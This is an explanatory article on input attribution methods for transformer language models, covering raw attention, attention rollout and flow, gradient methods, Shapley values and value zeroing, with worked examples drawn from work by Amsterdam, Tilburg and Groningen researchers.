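# Attention flow, value zeroing and related attribution methods for language models from Amsterdam, Tilburg and Groningen

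## What does it mean for one token to influence another?

Input attribution is a way of explaining what a neural network did with a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that a text is split into before the model processes it. An attribution for a text of n tokens is a list of n numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this a highlight explanation, and people usually see it as a text with the high-scoring words coloured in. The scores can measure contributions to the model's final output, such as the word it predicts, or to one of the internal representations it computes along the way.

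Several attribution methods for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, come from three Dutch groups. Willem Zuidema's group is at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała work in cognitive science and artificial intelligence at Tilburg University, and Arianna Bisazza works with the computational linguists in Groningen. The InDeep project (Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound) brought them together with colleagues in Nijmegen and at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. It received 2 million euros from the Dutch research council NWO and in-kind contributions from companies such as KPN and Deloitte. The project was originally planned to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026, but VU Amsterdam now lists it as active until 31 August 2027. Some of the attribution work is older than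 the project. The first InDeep doctorate was Gabriele Sarti's, on machine translation, at Groningen in December 2025, according to InDeep's *Events* page.

### One sentence through one layer

In "the key to the cabinets is", the verb agrees with "key", although "cabinets" is closer and plural. Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an agreement attractor. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) chose this kind of sentence in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because it comes with a clear hypothesis about which word a model must use to succeed. In such controlled sentences, the cue word is the one word that determines the right answer, here "key".

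If a mask, a placeholder token, replaces the verb, a model such as BERT (a transformer Google released in 2018) can predict the missing word. The input then has six tokens: "the", "key", "to", "the", "cabinets" and the mask. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer replaces every vector with a new one. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) write out the steps for one layer in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, starting from the vector xᵢ at position i.

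The layer multiplies xᵢ by three trained matrices, adding a trained offset each time, and so obtains a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. (The key vector has nothing to do with the word "key"; every token has one.) Queries and keys determine how much position i draws on position j:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called the attention weights. As an invented example, suppose the mask's query scores 2 against "key", 1 against "cabinets" and 0 against the other four tokens, including the mask itself. Softmax then gives "key" a weight of about 0.52, "cabinets" 0.19 and each of the others 0.07.

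The value vectors hold the content that a token passes on. The layer adds them up in proportion to the weights:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own matrices. BERT's base version has 12 heads per layer. The layer then joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one more matrix.

The layer then adds the old vector xᵢ to zᵢ through a residual connection, so the mask keeps its earlier representation along with what it has just received. Layer normalisation rescales the sum to a standard range. Next, the feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. A second residual connection and a second normalisation produce the mask's new vector, x̃ᵢ.

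The layer has brought information from other tokens into the mask's representation, which is called context mixing. Only the attention step moves information between positions, but every later step affects how much of it remains. The feed-forward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters, can amplify or weaken what came from "key".

Raw attention, which treats the weights αᵢⱼ as importance scores, leaves all of that out, even the value vectors. If the value vector of "key" had length 0.1 and that of "cabinets" length 2, their weighted contributions would have lengths of about 0.05 and 0.38. "Cabinets" would then contribute more than seven times as much as "key", despite receiving little more than a third as much attention. Something similar occurs in trained models. Kobayashi and colleagues, cited by Mohebbi and colleagues, found that for frequent tokens, attention weights correlate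 negatively with the lengths of the transformed value vectors.

### Influence on a representation, influence on the output

Context mixing is about how much one token shapes another's vector, such as how much "key" shaped the mask's vector in layer 4. This can differ from a token's effect on the output, such as how much "key" raised the probability of "is". For example, "cabinets" might change the mask's vector a great deal by adding information about furniture that doesn't affect whether the verb is singular. It should then get a high score from a method that measures context mixing and a low score from one that measures effect on the output.

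Attention weights are harder to interpret in deeper layers because each layer mixes information between positions. In the first layer, the vector at the position of "cabinets" represents that word. By layer 6, it may also contain a good deal of information about "key", so high attention to that position can no longer be read simply as attention to "cabinets". Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout and attention flow to trace attention weights back to the input words.

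The most direct way to measure a token's influence on the output is to remove it. Abnar and Zuidema use a version called blank-out, which replaces each input token in turn with a token for an unknown word and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence, 0.45 when "key" is replaced and 0.93 when "cabinets" is replaced. Then "key" scores 0.45 and "cabinets" scores −0.03. The procedure is easy to understand and takes one run of the model per token, plus one for the intact sentence. However, a sentence with a replaced token may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the probability can fall because the input is odd, whether or not the missing word mattered.

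Removal can also measure influence within a single layer. Value zeroing, introduced by Mohebbi and colleagues, sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's output vectors for the other tokens change.

### Scores from gradients

Gradient-based attribution leaves the sentence intact. Let f be the output score we want to explain, such as the model's score for "is". In contrastive attribution, f is the difference between two scores, such as the score for "is" minus the score for "are", to explain why the model scored one above the other. The gradient of f with respect to a token's input vector measures how fast f changes when that vector changes slightly. The common methods use the gradient in different ways. In the table, x is the actual input and x′ is a baseline that represents an absent input, such as a row of zero vectors. The last column applies each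 method to the toy model f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0.

| Method | Score for token i | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | the size of the gradient, ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖ | 0 |
| Input × gradient | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | the change in each unit's activation relative to the baseline, passed back layer by layer so that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) | 1 |

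The toy model shows a problem called saturation. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and input × gradient assign the input a score of 0, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on half of that path and 0 on the other half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives ½, and multiplies this by the change in input, so its score is also 1.

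Toolkits use "saliency" for the size of the gradient, as in the table. Bastings and Filippova call that quantity "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for methods that also take the input into account, because a model may be sensitive to a position whose current content contributed little to the output.

Attribution scores can depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct, but they explain different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that published scores should come with the assumptions behind them. Choosing a baseline is a practical difficulty for language,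 because there is no agreed vector for "no word here".

### Dividing the credit when tokens act together

In the product x₁x₂, neither input has an effect alone, so dividing the credit between them requires a rule. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. It averages a contributor's marginal effect over all orders in which the contributors could be added.

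Suppose a model's output is 0 without tokens *a* and *b*, 1 with *a* alone, 2 with *b* alone, and 5 with both. If *a* is added first, it contributes 1 and *b* contributes the remaining 4. If *b* is added first, it contributes 2 and *a* contributes 3. Averaged over the two orders, *a* contributes (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and *b* contributes (4 + 2)/2 = 3. These averages sum to 5, the output with both tokens.

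In the same case, removing a from the pair reduces the effect by 3 and removing b reduces it by 4, so blank-out's scores add up to 7, more than the joint effect of 5. The separate effects of the tokens, 1 and 2, add up to only 3. The remaining 2 is the feature interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. Blank-out counts it twice, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each token. Agreement also involves interaction, because a plural noun matters for a verb only if it is that verb's subject, which depends on the other words.

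Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors receive equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything receives zero, and a contributor's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. Calculating the shares exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens, which means over a million subsets for a 20-token sentence, so in practice people approximate. They also have to decide what to give the model in place of an absent token, which is the baseline problem again.

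### Faithful and plausible explanations

There are many ways to compute a score, so we need a standard for choosing among them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how well it convinces people or matches what they expect. A heat map that highlights "key" is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, but it may not be faithful, because the model may have chosen "is" in some other way, such as by guessing the more frequent verb form.

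Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that never took place, which they suggest may be the worst case. An explanation can also be useful to people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

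From this, Jacovi and Goldberg derive a strict rule that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of the explanation or labels that people supply, since both favour plausible explanations. Tests with cue words come close to breaking this rule, because the linguist decides in advance which word ought to matter. Mohebbi and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing agreement tasks on which the model is right at least 96 per cent of the time. A model could hardly do so well without using the cue, though its accuracy does not show in which layer it uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies, so somebody can always find an input on which a given method fails. It is much harder to agree on how to measure the degree, and Sun still treats the reliability of existing measures as an open research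 problem in 2026.

### The dispute over raw attention

Many papers of the 2010s presented attention weights as attributions. The weights are convenient for this because the model already computes them, and they give each token a positive number, with the numbers summing to one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Its main models were BiLSTMs with a single attention step on top, rather than transformers. BiLSTMs are older networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions.

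Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leaving words out. In a BiLSTM, the rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.4 for film-review sentences and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention step, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.65. This difference suggests that agreement is lower in the BiLSTM because the vector that receives the attention already contains information from the other words.

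They then changed the attention weights but kept the rest of the network the same. For one negative review, the model's output was 0.01, near the negative end of the scale, with most attention on "waste". An artificial set of weights that moved the attention to "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically shifted the output by 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that hardly changed the prediction, even though they were almost as different from the originals as the measure allows. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

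Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the artificial weights. The network had learned to compute its attention together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace broke that link by choosing new weights freely for each text. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to reproduce only one number, so it would be surprising if no alternative existed, and the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

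Their own tests were stricter. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights on all words did almost as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets were no use for testing whether attention explains predictions. On the others, they trained a complete adversarial model to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) with the original attention, 0.888 when it learned its own weights, and 0.700 with the adversarial model's weights.

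That last result shows that trained attention contains information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence that attention is faithful, because weights that help a different network may not describe what the original network relied on. The two papers disagree less about faithfulness than you would expect from their titles. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one, and that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for the single true account cautious.

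Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked gradient-based, propagation and removal methods, which exist to show which input words mattered most for a prediction. Most participants wanted to know this as developers, who need explanations faithful to the model's computation. These methods follow that computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way. Gradients are also nearly as easy to obtain as attention weights, since they need only one backward pass through the network and a line of code. Researchers had even been checking attention against gradients, which raises the question of why they did not use the gradients to begin with.

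The argument is persuasive for that goal and that user, but it applies only to them. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular gradient method, concede that some give unreliable results, and doubt that any list of per-word scores can fully explain a deep network. They also consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate subject of study. A gradient of the output does not by itself describe how one layer mixed its tokens.

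The case against raw attention is stronger for transformers, which stack many attention steps where the BiLSTMs had one. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on verb agreement and compared its raw attention with blank-out scores on 2,000 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. They kept the attention weights but added a rough account of what the weights leave out, beginning with the residual connection.

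## How do attention rollout and attention flow trace attention back to the input?

Attention rollout and attention flow both treat a transformer as a graph. Every position in every layer is a node, and edges connect it to the positions it attends to in the layer below, down to the input tokens. Each edge has an attention weight. To find how much a position in layer 6 depends on the word "key", both methods follow all the routes from that position down to "key" and combine the weights along them, but they combine them in different ways.

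A graph built from attention weights alone would omit the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema add it first. Let W be one layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, so that row i shows how position i divides its attention. Let V be the matrix of token vectors entering the layer. They approximate the layer's output as

V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which carries each token's old vector forward unchanged. The rows of W + I each sum to two, so they halve the matrix to get proportions again:

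A = 0.5W + 0.5I

### A worked example

In this invented example, a network has two tokens and two layers. In layer 1, token 1 gives itself a raw attention weight of 0.2 and token 2 a weight of 0.8. Token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself. The correction turns these rows into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). In layer 2, token 1's raw weights of (0.4, 0.6) become (0.7, 0.3). We want to know how much token 1's vector after layer 2 depends on each input.

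Rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

- input 1: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51
- input 2: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

This is ordinary matrix multiplication, so for a network with L layers rollout is the product A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1.

Flow treats a weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. The score of an input is the largest amount that can run from the chosen position down to that input. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. A path can therefore carry only as much as its narrowest edge allows:

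- input 1: min(0.7, 0.6) + min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.9
- input 2: min(0.7, 0.4) + min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7

We can add the flows along the two paths here because the paths share no edges. In deeper networks the paths overlap, so finding the maximum total flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

The scores differ for two reasons. Rollout reduces a path's contribution at every step, whereas flow limits it only by the edge with the smallest capacity. Rollout also divides a fixed total of 1 among the inputs, while flow solves a separate problem for each input, with the whole network available each time. The edge with capacity 0.7 helps carry flow in the calculations for both input 1 and input 2, which is why the flow scores sum to 1.6. In Abnar and Zuidema's heat maps, rollout concentrates high scores on a few tokens, while flow spreads them over a group.

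Flow also takes much more computation. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a computational complexity of O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow. Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the computation by about four for rollout and about sixteen for flow.

### Results on verb agreement and sentiment

The agreement model from the previous section reads a sentence up to the verb and classifies the missing verb as singular or plural. It has eight heads per layer and is right 96 per cent of the time. Its classifier reads the final vector of an extra token called CLS, so Abnar and Zuidema traced the attention of CLS back to the words. They compared the resulting scores with blank-out, as they had done for raw attention, and with input gradients. They also made the gradient comparison on 100 film-review sentences for DistilBERT, a compressed version of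 BERT, after it was trained to classify sentiment. The table shows the average rank correlations for the last layer.

| Method | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On verb number, both methods do much better than raw attention in the last layer. However, raw attention in the first layer already agreed with both measures almost as well as rollout did after six layers (its correlation with gradients was 0.53). Tracing's advantage is that its scores stay useful deeper in the network, where raw attention becomes nearly uniform. Flow reached 0.70 by layer 3 and rollout by layer 5.

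The sentiment results are much weaker. The three methods differ by at most 0.05, and the standard deviation across sentences is about 0.2, so they are hardly evidence that tracing helps. Blank-out scores are missing for this model, which makes it hard to tell whether the attention scores or the gradients are at fault. The agreement result, from a small model trained on one task with a clear cue word, did not carry over to a pretrained model on a task with many relevant words.

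Abnar and Zuidema also looked at individual sentences. When the agreement model correctly classified a sentence with the subject "article" and the attractor "systems", both methods gave high scores to both nouns, so a high score did not distinguish the subject from the attractor. They then gave BERT two sentences with a masked pronoun, such as "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", and checked whether the higher score went to the person whose gender matched the pronoun BERT rated more likely. It did in both sentences for flow and in one for rollout, but two sentences can show little more than how the methods might be used.

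### Checking the assumptions

Rollout and flow assume that attention and the residual connection matter equally, that the heads can be averaged, and that the value vectors and the feed-forward network can be ignored. Later work has tested most of these assumptions.

The equal weighting comes from the algebra above, which counts V and WV once each regardless of their size. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the sizes. They split each vector leaving the attention step into a part from other tokens and a part from the token's own earlier vector. Their context-mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths. Under Abnar and Zuidema's assumption, it would average 48.6 per cent in BERT and 47.9 per cent in RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. The measured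 averages were 18.8 and 16.2 per cent. In BERT the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent across tokens and layers, so replacing 0.5 with a better constant would not be enough.

The constant can affect which token scores highest. In the worked example, rollout gave 0.51 to input 1 and 0.49 to input 2. With an attention weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25. Without the residual connection, they would be 0.44 and 0.56, so input 2 would score higher.

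In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) changed two parts of rollout, separately and together, and measured how well the scores for a BERT sentiment classifier agreed with a gradient-times-input score. The original version had a correlation of −0.24. Replacing the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted value vectors, with the residual still fixed at one half, gave 0.48. Measuring the residual's share as well raised this to 0.73. Measuring the residual but keeping plain attention weights gave only 0.19, so on this dataset leaving out the value vectors reduced agreement more than using the wrong residual weight. On hate-speech data, the two changes helped about equally (0.48 and 0.53).

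Adding more detail sometimes lowered the correlation. When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first of a layer's two normalisation steps, it fell from 0.73 to −0.21. Including both gave 0.77, their best result. These correlations are with a gradient-based attribution method, so they show that the repaired rollout resembles gradients but are only indirect evidence that it is faithful.

Averaging the heads can hide a token that matters. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer." The classifier assigned a probability of 0.01 to positive sentiment, which rose to 0.59 when they added a smiley. Yet flow computed from the averaged heads still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the smiley little importance. When they calculated flow separately for each head,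 some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the smiley.

Examining heads separately is difficult because every layer combines the results of its heads before passing them on. Abnar and Zuidema suggest using one head's weights in the layer of interest and the combined weights in all layers below. This avoids assuming that a head receives information only from the same-numbered head in the previous layer.

None of these repairs fully accounts for the feed-forward network. The network has a non-linear step, so its output for a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its outputs for each input. Modarressi and colleagues therefore could not split that output between tokens as they did with attention, and they left out the network's direct effect. Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse the network.

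### Why the first token gets so much credit in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema's experiments used encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole text. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, are decoders with a causal mask, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards early tokens in decoders, and advised users to normalise the weights first, according to how many positions each token can attend to.

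The bias arises even if a model has no preference for any token. Suppose a decoder with no residual connections reads four tokens, and each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. After one layer, rollout from the last position gives each input a score of 0.25. After two layers, the scores from first token to last are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. After three, the first token has 0.72. Its score grows because every position passes weight to it, while the first position can pass weight only to itself.

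Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this is general. In a causal transformer without residual connections, if the query and key matrices have bounded size and the value matrices do not amplify vectors without limit, all the cumulative attention converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. For equal attention in a long text, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula. If x is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is

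(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every token has an influence of 1. With two layers, a token one per cent of the way into the text has an influence of 4.6, and a token in the middle has 0.69.

Chowdhury presents the formula as the true origin of attention sinks, which are tokens, often including the first, that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. I would separate sinks from the formula's bias, because a sink is a high weight within a single layer, while the formula assumes equal weights in every layer and still produces a bias when it combines the layers.

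Trained attention sinks can add to this bias. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which sinks weakened when researchers replaced softmax, which gives every visible token some weight, with a function that can give zero weight. Metzger and colleagues adapted attention flow for decoders and rescaled it to try to remove the effect of position. The first token still contributed the most to the flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, regardless of the text.

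The influence of tokens in real models is far less concentrated than these scores suggest. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested ten decoders with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They used gradients to measure the average influence of each position on the next-token prediction, and usually found a U shape, with more influence at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle. They compared this profile with three versions of rollout, using a distance that is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 when one has all its weight at the start of the text and the other has all its weight at the end. The average distance was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with Abnar and Zuidema's fixed weight of one half.

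The third version measured attention's share λ separately in each layer, from the lengths of the vectors before the layer's attention step (X), after it (X′) and of the update that attention adds (U):

λ = (‖X′‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X′‖)

If X has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, λ is (12 + 2 − 10)/24, or about 0.17. With these measured shares, the average distance fell to 0.09. Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved, under conditions similar to Wu and colleagues', that the first token receives all the weight in an infinitely deep model only if the shares add up to infinity. They do when each share is fixed at one half, so the original correction delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

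This is good evidence that the fixed residual weight causes much of rollout's bias in decoders. But the profiles are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the repaired rollout finds the right word in a particular sentence. For some of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues even removed the content of the text from the attention weights and kept only the effects of position.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

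Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value averages a contributor's marginal effect over all orders in which the contributors can be added, and it has properties they consider necessary for a faithful explanation. They argued that flow scores are Shapley values, and that raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out scores such as blank-out cannot be, except in degenerate cases. For example, if either of two tokens is enough for a prediction, removing only one has no effect, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, whereas the Shapley value would give them equal credit.

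In their argument for flow, the players are the tokens in one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole network. They argue that because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, blocking one token removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. A token would then add the same amount regardless of the order in which the tokens joined, so its average marginal effect would equal its flow.

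Metzger and colleagues pointed out that tokens without a direct connection can still draw on the same limited capacity elsewhere in the network. This problem also occurs in the worked example, where input 1 can receive 0.9 alone and input 2 can receive 0.7 alone, but together they can receive only 1.0, because the edges leaving the top position have capacities of 0.7 and 0.3. Input 1 therefore adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second. The Shapley values of this game are 0.6 and 0.4, which match neither the flow scores nor the rollout scores.

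In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found another gap, which is that a network can have many maximum flows. In the example, the total flow is 1.0, and input 1 can receive anything from 0.3 to 0.9 of it, with the rest going to input 2. The algorithm could return any of these splits, so the scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define are not unique. Rollout's split of 0.51 and 0.49 is also a possible maximum flow, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that rollout's scores are not Shapley values.

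Both teams repaired the proof by changing how the game defines the payoff of a group of tokens. Metzger and colleagues calculate each token's flow separately and define a group's payoff as the sum of those flows. In the example, the sum would be 1.6, more than the network can carry. They acknowledge that this makes the result trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the optimisation, called a log barrier, that keeps every flow away from zero and from its capacity. This makes the solution unique, but they too define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of a game defined this way, so calling the scores Shapley values is no evidence that they are right.

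Even a flawless proof would apply only to the flow network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that their payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. That is doubtful for a single output position, such as CLS. The attention weights leaving it sum to 1 and the layers below can always carry that amount, so the total flow is 1 for every sentence, however confident the model is. To explain an output, the payoff has to involve that output, and Sarpong and Commey note that the payoff is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

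Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the capacities depend on the model's output. Their most successful variant multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. An edge then has a high capacity only if the model attends along it and a small increase in that attention would raise the output score. They tested this on five text-classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring 10 to 90 per cent of tokens and recording the average fall in the probability of the predicted label.

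On short film reviews, the fall was 0.427 for this variant, 0.371 for flow with plain attention weights and 0.322 for rollout. On long film reviews, the figures were 0.498, 0.313 and 0.354. The gradient variant did best on four of the five datasets, though it beat integrated gradients by only 0.005 on two of them. On the fifth, Yelp reviews, several older methods did better. Flow with plain weights was still mediocre, and did worse than even raw attention on the long reviews, so the improvement seems to come from the gradients rather than from the Shapley property. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested only encoders on classification. The optimisation also still gets slower as texts get longer.

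## How does value zeroing measure what a token contributes?

Rollout can combine any layer-by-layer scores, not only attention weights, so its results depend on how well those scores describe each layer. Value zeroing produces these scores by removing the content one token passes on in a layer and measuring how far another token's output vector moves. Mohebbi and colleagues developed it after several other groups had tried to correct attention weights by calculation.

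### Corrections by calculation

An attention step adds up contributions from the tokens, so its result can be split exactly into those contributions. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced norm-based analysis, which measures the length of each contribution, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the attention step's last matrix multiplication. In BERT, this analysis helped explain why the separator token, which only marks the end of a passage, receives so much attention. The larger the attention weight on this token, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and vector length), while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated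 (0.06).

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the first layer normalisation to their analysis, which gave a context-mixing ratio of about 19 per cent in BERT. GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues' corrected version of attention rollout, also includes the second normalisation. The feed-forward network affects GlobEnc's scores only indirectly, because the second normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a vector that includes the network's output.

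Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, identified two problems with using vector length to measure a token's contribution. A long vector may point away from the output it is supposed to explain, and a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate its length. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each token's contribution by how close it is to the output of the attention step, after the residual connection and normalisation. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in all dimensions. ALTI combines the layers by rollout and does not account for the feed-forward network. Across three models and four datasets, removing the tokens ALTI scored highest reduced the predicted probability more than removing those scored highest by gradient-based methods,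 though the differences were small for short sentences.

### Zeroing one value vector

Value zeroing avoids having to split the feed-forward network's output between tokens, because it runs the network again. To measure how much token j contributes to position i in one layer, Mohebbi and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Run the layer normally and keep the output vector x̃ᵢ.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every attention head, but keep all queries, keys and attention weights.
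3. Compute the rest of the layer again, with its residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward network. Call the new output x̃ᵢ^¬j.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ, x̃ᵢ^¬j)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows with the angle between them. Repeating the procedure for every pair of tokens gives a matrix for each layer, in which row i shows how much each token contributes to position i. For their comparisons, Mohebbi and colleagues divide each row by its sum so that its scores add up to 1.

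Value zeroing replaces token j's value vector with zeros but keeps its attention weight, so no other token can take its place. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change its query and key, which would shift the attention weights away from the pattern under study. *Value Zeroing*, a blog post by the first author, Hosein Mohebbi, gives an example from earlier work by Madsen. A sentiment model reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." and attends mostly to "great". Masking "great" leaves the model's confidence unchanged because its attention moves to "liked". Someone who saw only the unchanged confidence might conclude that "great" had played no part in the original prediction.

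Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, so it does not measure how a token influences its neighbours by changing where they attend. For instance, a token's key can draw attention away from another word. Circuit tracing misses this influence for the same reason.

The blog post also shows scores for RoBERTa on the sentence "Either you win the game or you [mask] the game". In the first two layers, tokens mix mostly with their neighbours, and "either" exchanges information with "or". In layers 4 to 7, words mix with their counterparts in the other half of the sentence, such as "win" with the mask. In layers 9 to 11, many positions draw on "win" and "or", and in the last layer tokens hardly mix. Mohebbi chose this example because he liked the pattern, so it doesn't test the method.

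### A worked example

Suppose a layer has no normalisation and no feed-forward network. A target position gives an attention weight of 0.7 to token 1 and 0.3 to token 2, and none to itself. The value vectors of the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the residual connection adds the target's old vector, (1, 1). The output is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1.7, 1.6)

Zeroing token 1's value vector changes the output to (1, 1.6), at a cosine distance of 0.033 from the original. Zeroing token 2's changes it to (1.7, 1), at a distance of 0.025. Dividing each distance by their sum gives scores of about 0.57 for token 1 and 0.43 for token 2. Token 2's score is higher than its attention weight of 0.3 because its value vector is twice as long as token 1's.

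The table compares this with the other methods on the same layer, again leaving out normalisation.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Target's own old vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.70 | 0.30 | not included |
| Norm-based, attention only | 0.54 | 0.46 | not included |
| Norm-based, with residual | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| ALTI | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Value zeroing | 0.57 | 0.43 | not included |

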